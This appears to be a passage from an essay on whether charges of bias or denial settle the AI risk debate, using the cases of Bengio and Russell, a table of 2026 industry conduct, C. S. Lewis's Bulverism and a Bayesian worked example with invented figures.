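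### The same charges in reverse

Sceptics have made plenty of accusations too. The descriptions of AI safety concerns that Yampolskiy has collected include "crypto-religious", "luddite", "paranoid" and "fear of technology, opportunism, or ignorance". Most of these are insults, but some contain a claim that evidence could support or undermine.

Oren Etzioni, while head of the Allen Institute for AI, compared fear of killer robots to the fears of weavers at the start of the industrial era. When people don't know how a technology will affect them, he said, "our fearful minds fill in the details". This would explain why the public is gloomier about AI than experts are, but not why researchers who know the vocabulary of AI safety worry more than those who don't, or why Bengio and Hinton became worried after long careers in the field.

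Russell calls Etzioni's remark an ad hominem argument, one that attacks people instead of their view. He points out that Alan Turing and Marvin Minsky, who helped found the field, had also raised concerns, and that nobody calls nuclear engineers Luddites for wanting to control a fission reaction. At the end of the article, he asks AI researchers to give up "tribal name-calling". But Russell had himself suggested that tribalism lay behind a report he disagreed with, so this good advice applies to him as well as to Etzioni.

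Another charge, that people who worry about AI are just pessimistic about society, has some support from psychology. Tali Sharot, who helped to introduce the disputed belief-updating method, has also written that people are commonly hopeful about their own future but despair about their country's. An AI catastrophe would happen to the expert and to everyone else, so it is hard to say which tendency would affect an expert's estimate more. If it is the pessimism about society, this common tendency would raise estimates of AI risk.

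The comparison with religion is harder to test, because a warning can resemble a failed prophecy and still be true. A better test is whether the people giving the warnings would ever accept good news. Bengio has accepted some, at least about his own work. In January 2026 he told Goldman that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the previous year, because he had become confident that developers could build AI systems without hidden goals.

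Bengio's optimism about such systems could also be explained by motive. He had launched a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop them, and it depends on donors who want them to work. He admits that few others who worry about catastrophic AI risk share his view. He may well be right about the research, but there is about as good a case for calling his optimism motivated as there is for his earlier calm, because both times he had a stake in his belief as well as technical reasons for it.

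The last charge is that warning about AI brings status and money. Yampolskiy and Ambartsoumean reply that AI safety can't be much of a money-making scheme, because humanity would be better off if safety turned out to be easy and all its researchers lost their jobs. That is true, but it doesn't show that someone whose job depends on a danger can judge its size impartially. An engineer at an AI company could give a similar defence, since surviving would benefit her more than getting rich.

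AI developers gain money and admiration if people think AI is safe, and safety researchers gain grants and attention if people think it is dangerous. Both statements are true, but neither shows who is mistaken. Similar statements apply to nuclear power and climate change, so neither depends on any fact about AI.

### What denial predicts about 2026

In 2026, AI industry employees signed a letter on pacing AI, lab leaders warned about the technology they were building, and developers paused some training. Other executives and researchers rejected a slowdown. Someone could explain all of this behaviour with or without denial, depending on which conclusion they were determined to reach.

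| Conduct | Explained by denial | Explained without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Employees ask for a slower pace | They have overcome their denial | They think the risk is high and can't slow the industry down alone |
| Leaders warn but keep building | They accept the danger only in words | They expect a less careful rival to take their place |
| A company pauses training | Events made the danger impossible to ignore | It is taking a precaution, or avoiding lawsuits |
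| Executives reject a slowdown | They are in denial | They think the risk is low, or that rivals won't slow down |

If every row confirms the theory, observing what people did can't be evidence for it. To be testable, the theory has to rule something out in advance.

AI leaders have warned that the technology could be catastrophic. Their warnings refute the claim that denial stops everyone with a large stake in AI from admitting this, but they can't refute the more cautious claim that larger stakes lower people's estimates of the risk on average.

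Yampolskiy's category of implicit denial, or accepting a risk without acting on it, is particularly hard to test this way. A laboratory leader who warns about AI and keeps building it could apparently avoid the charge of denial only by stopping. Bengio told Goldman that many leaders of the major laboratories share his concerns, and he has called the commercial pressure to automate work "irresistible". That pressure could keep a leader building even if she saw the danger clearly.

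For example, two companies might both believe that the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent if they race, 9.5 per cent if only one of them pauses, and 4 per cent if they both do. A company that pauses alone might lose its whole business to reduce the risk by half a percentage point. Its leader could refuse to pause alone and still agree to a joint pause, which would reduce the risk by 6 percentage points and leave neither company behind.

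Offering companies a joint pause that outsiders could verify would be a better test of denial than watching whether they pause alone. A leader who thought there was no danger would have no safety reason to accept. If a leader accepted, that would count against denial, unless she had another motive, such as saving money. If she refused, she might be in denial, but she might also honestly think the risk is low or doubt that the other companies would keep their word.

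A pause before any accident would be better evidence against normalcy bias than a pause after one, because a company with the bias might still pause once an accident had proved that something was wrong. Pauses are also better evidence than warnings that a company believes in the risk, because a pause costs money, while a warning can help advertise how powerful a product is.

### Checking the sum first

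The genetic fallacy is rejecting a belief because of where it came from, without asking whether it is true. In 1941 the writer C. S. Lewis coined the name "Bulverism" for a version of it, in which people assume that an opponent is wrong and explain only what led him to the error. Lewis named it after an imaginary boy, Ezekiel Bulver. In Lewis's story, Bulver's father argues that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and Bulver's mother replies that he only says so because he is a man.

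Lewis's remedy was to settle the facts first. If a man works out that he has a large balance at the bank, others have to check his arithmetic, not study his personality, to find out whether this is wishful thinking. His wishes matter only if the arithmetic is wrong, in which case they might help to explain the mistake.

Russell mostly answers the sceptics' arguments as well as calling them denial. Someone who answers a sceptic by quoting PauseAI's figure of 80 per cent for normalcy bias hasn't tested the sceptic's argument at all, even if the figure is sound. Refuting an argument also doesn't show that its conclusion is false. AI could be safe even if the harmlessness of calculators is a terrible reason for thinking so.

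Lewis's rule is hard to apply to AI because nobody can complete the calculation. People disagree about the premises, and most of the public couldn't check the technical ones anyway. They have to decide how far to trust experts, so the experts' motives matter. Anyone with the training can check an engineer's proof, whoever pays her, but if she only says that a system is safe, her listeners are relying on her judgement and can reasonably ask whether something has distorted it. A probability of extinction given without supporting reasoning is closer to that kind of assurance than to a proof.

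Two sides can accuse each other of bias without being equally biased, so their accusations don't necessarily cancel out, contrary to the symmetry objection. If two accountants both have a reason to misreport a balance, but one stands to gain £100 and the other £1 million, their reports don't deserve equal trust. The objection does show that the accuser needs to measure how much bias there is on each side, which nobody has yet done well for AI.

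### How much a biased expert's word is worth

Even if an accuser could prove that an expert was biased, that wouldn't show that AI is dangerous. A listener can use Bayes' rule to work out how much the proof should change her estimate of the danger. For example, she might think there is a 10 per cent chance that AI is dangerous and ask an expert, who either reassures or warns her.

An unbiased expert would give reassurance in 90 per cent of the worlds in which AI is safe and 30 per cent of those in which it is dangerous. A biased expert, who doesn't want to believe in the danger, would give it in 99 per cent of safe worlds and 85 per cent of dangerous ones. All these figures are invented. If the unbiased expert is reassuring, the probability of danger becomes

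(0.10 × 0.30) / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.90) ≈ 3.6%

and if the biased expert is reassuring, it becomes

(0.10 × 0.85) / (0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90 × 0.99) ≈ 8.7%

The same method gives the results for a warning.

| | After reassurance | After a warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unbiased expert | 3.6% | 44% |
| Biased expert | 8.7% | 62.5% |

The biased expert's reassurance is weak evidence, but it still lowers the probability slightly below the 10 per cent that the listener started with. Someone who concludes from "the experts are in denial" that "the danger is probably high" has made a mistake, because discounting the experts' reassurance gives no evidence of danger.

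Learning about the bias can still make a listener more worried. If she had trusted the expert and lowered her estimate to 3.6 per cent, she should raise it to 8.7 per cent when she learns that the expert was biased. This only reverses most of an adjustment that she shouldn't have made. Her estimate would go above 10 per cent only if she had other evidence, or if the expert was more likely to give reassurance when AI was dangerous than when it was safe. A company might behave like that if it defended its product only when it had something to hide. That would usually be deception, which is a much stronger accusation than denial.

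A listener usually doesn't know whether an expert is biased. If she thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that he is, his reassurance should bring her estimate of the risk to about 6.3 per cent and raise her estimate of the chance that he is biased to about 54 per cent.

Many biased experts can together provide good evidence if they reach their views independently. With these numbers, reassurance from ten of them would lower the probability of danger to about 2.4 per cent, which is lower than reassurance from one unbiased expert could bring it. But if the ten work in the same industry and repeat what they hear from each other, as in Bénabou's model of shared denial, their agreement may be little more evidence than one person's opinion. The strength of an accusation that a whole profession is in denial therefore depends heavily on whether its members reached their views independently.

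A warning from an expert biased toward thinking AI is safe is stronger evidence of danger than a warning from an unbiased expert, because the biased expert would hardly ever give one if AI were safe. This is the best argument for taking Bengio's change of mind seriously. He had built his career and identity on the belief that AI was good for the world, and he warned people about it anyway.

But there are thousands of AI researchers, and a few of them would issue warnings even if AI were safe. At these rates, about 10 of every 1,000 biased experts would issue warnings in a safe world, and about 150 would in a dangerous one. Ten famous converts therefore wouldn't show that the world was dangerous, because a safe world would have ten as well. A listener would need to know how many experts had stayed calm, but the converts are much easier to hear about.

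The calculation also applies to someone who is biased towards alarm. If a campaigner would give a warning in 99 per cent of dangerous worlds and 85 per cent of safe ones, her warning raises the probability of danger only from 10 to about 11.5 per cent. If she says that AI is safe, it falls to about 0.7 per cent. By that reasoning, Bengio's new optimism ought to count for a lot, since he had been one of the most alarmed people in the field. It counts for less if he now has a motive to believe that his own solution works.
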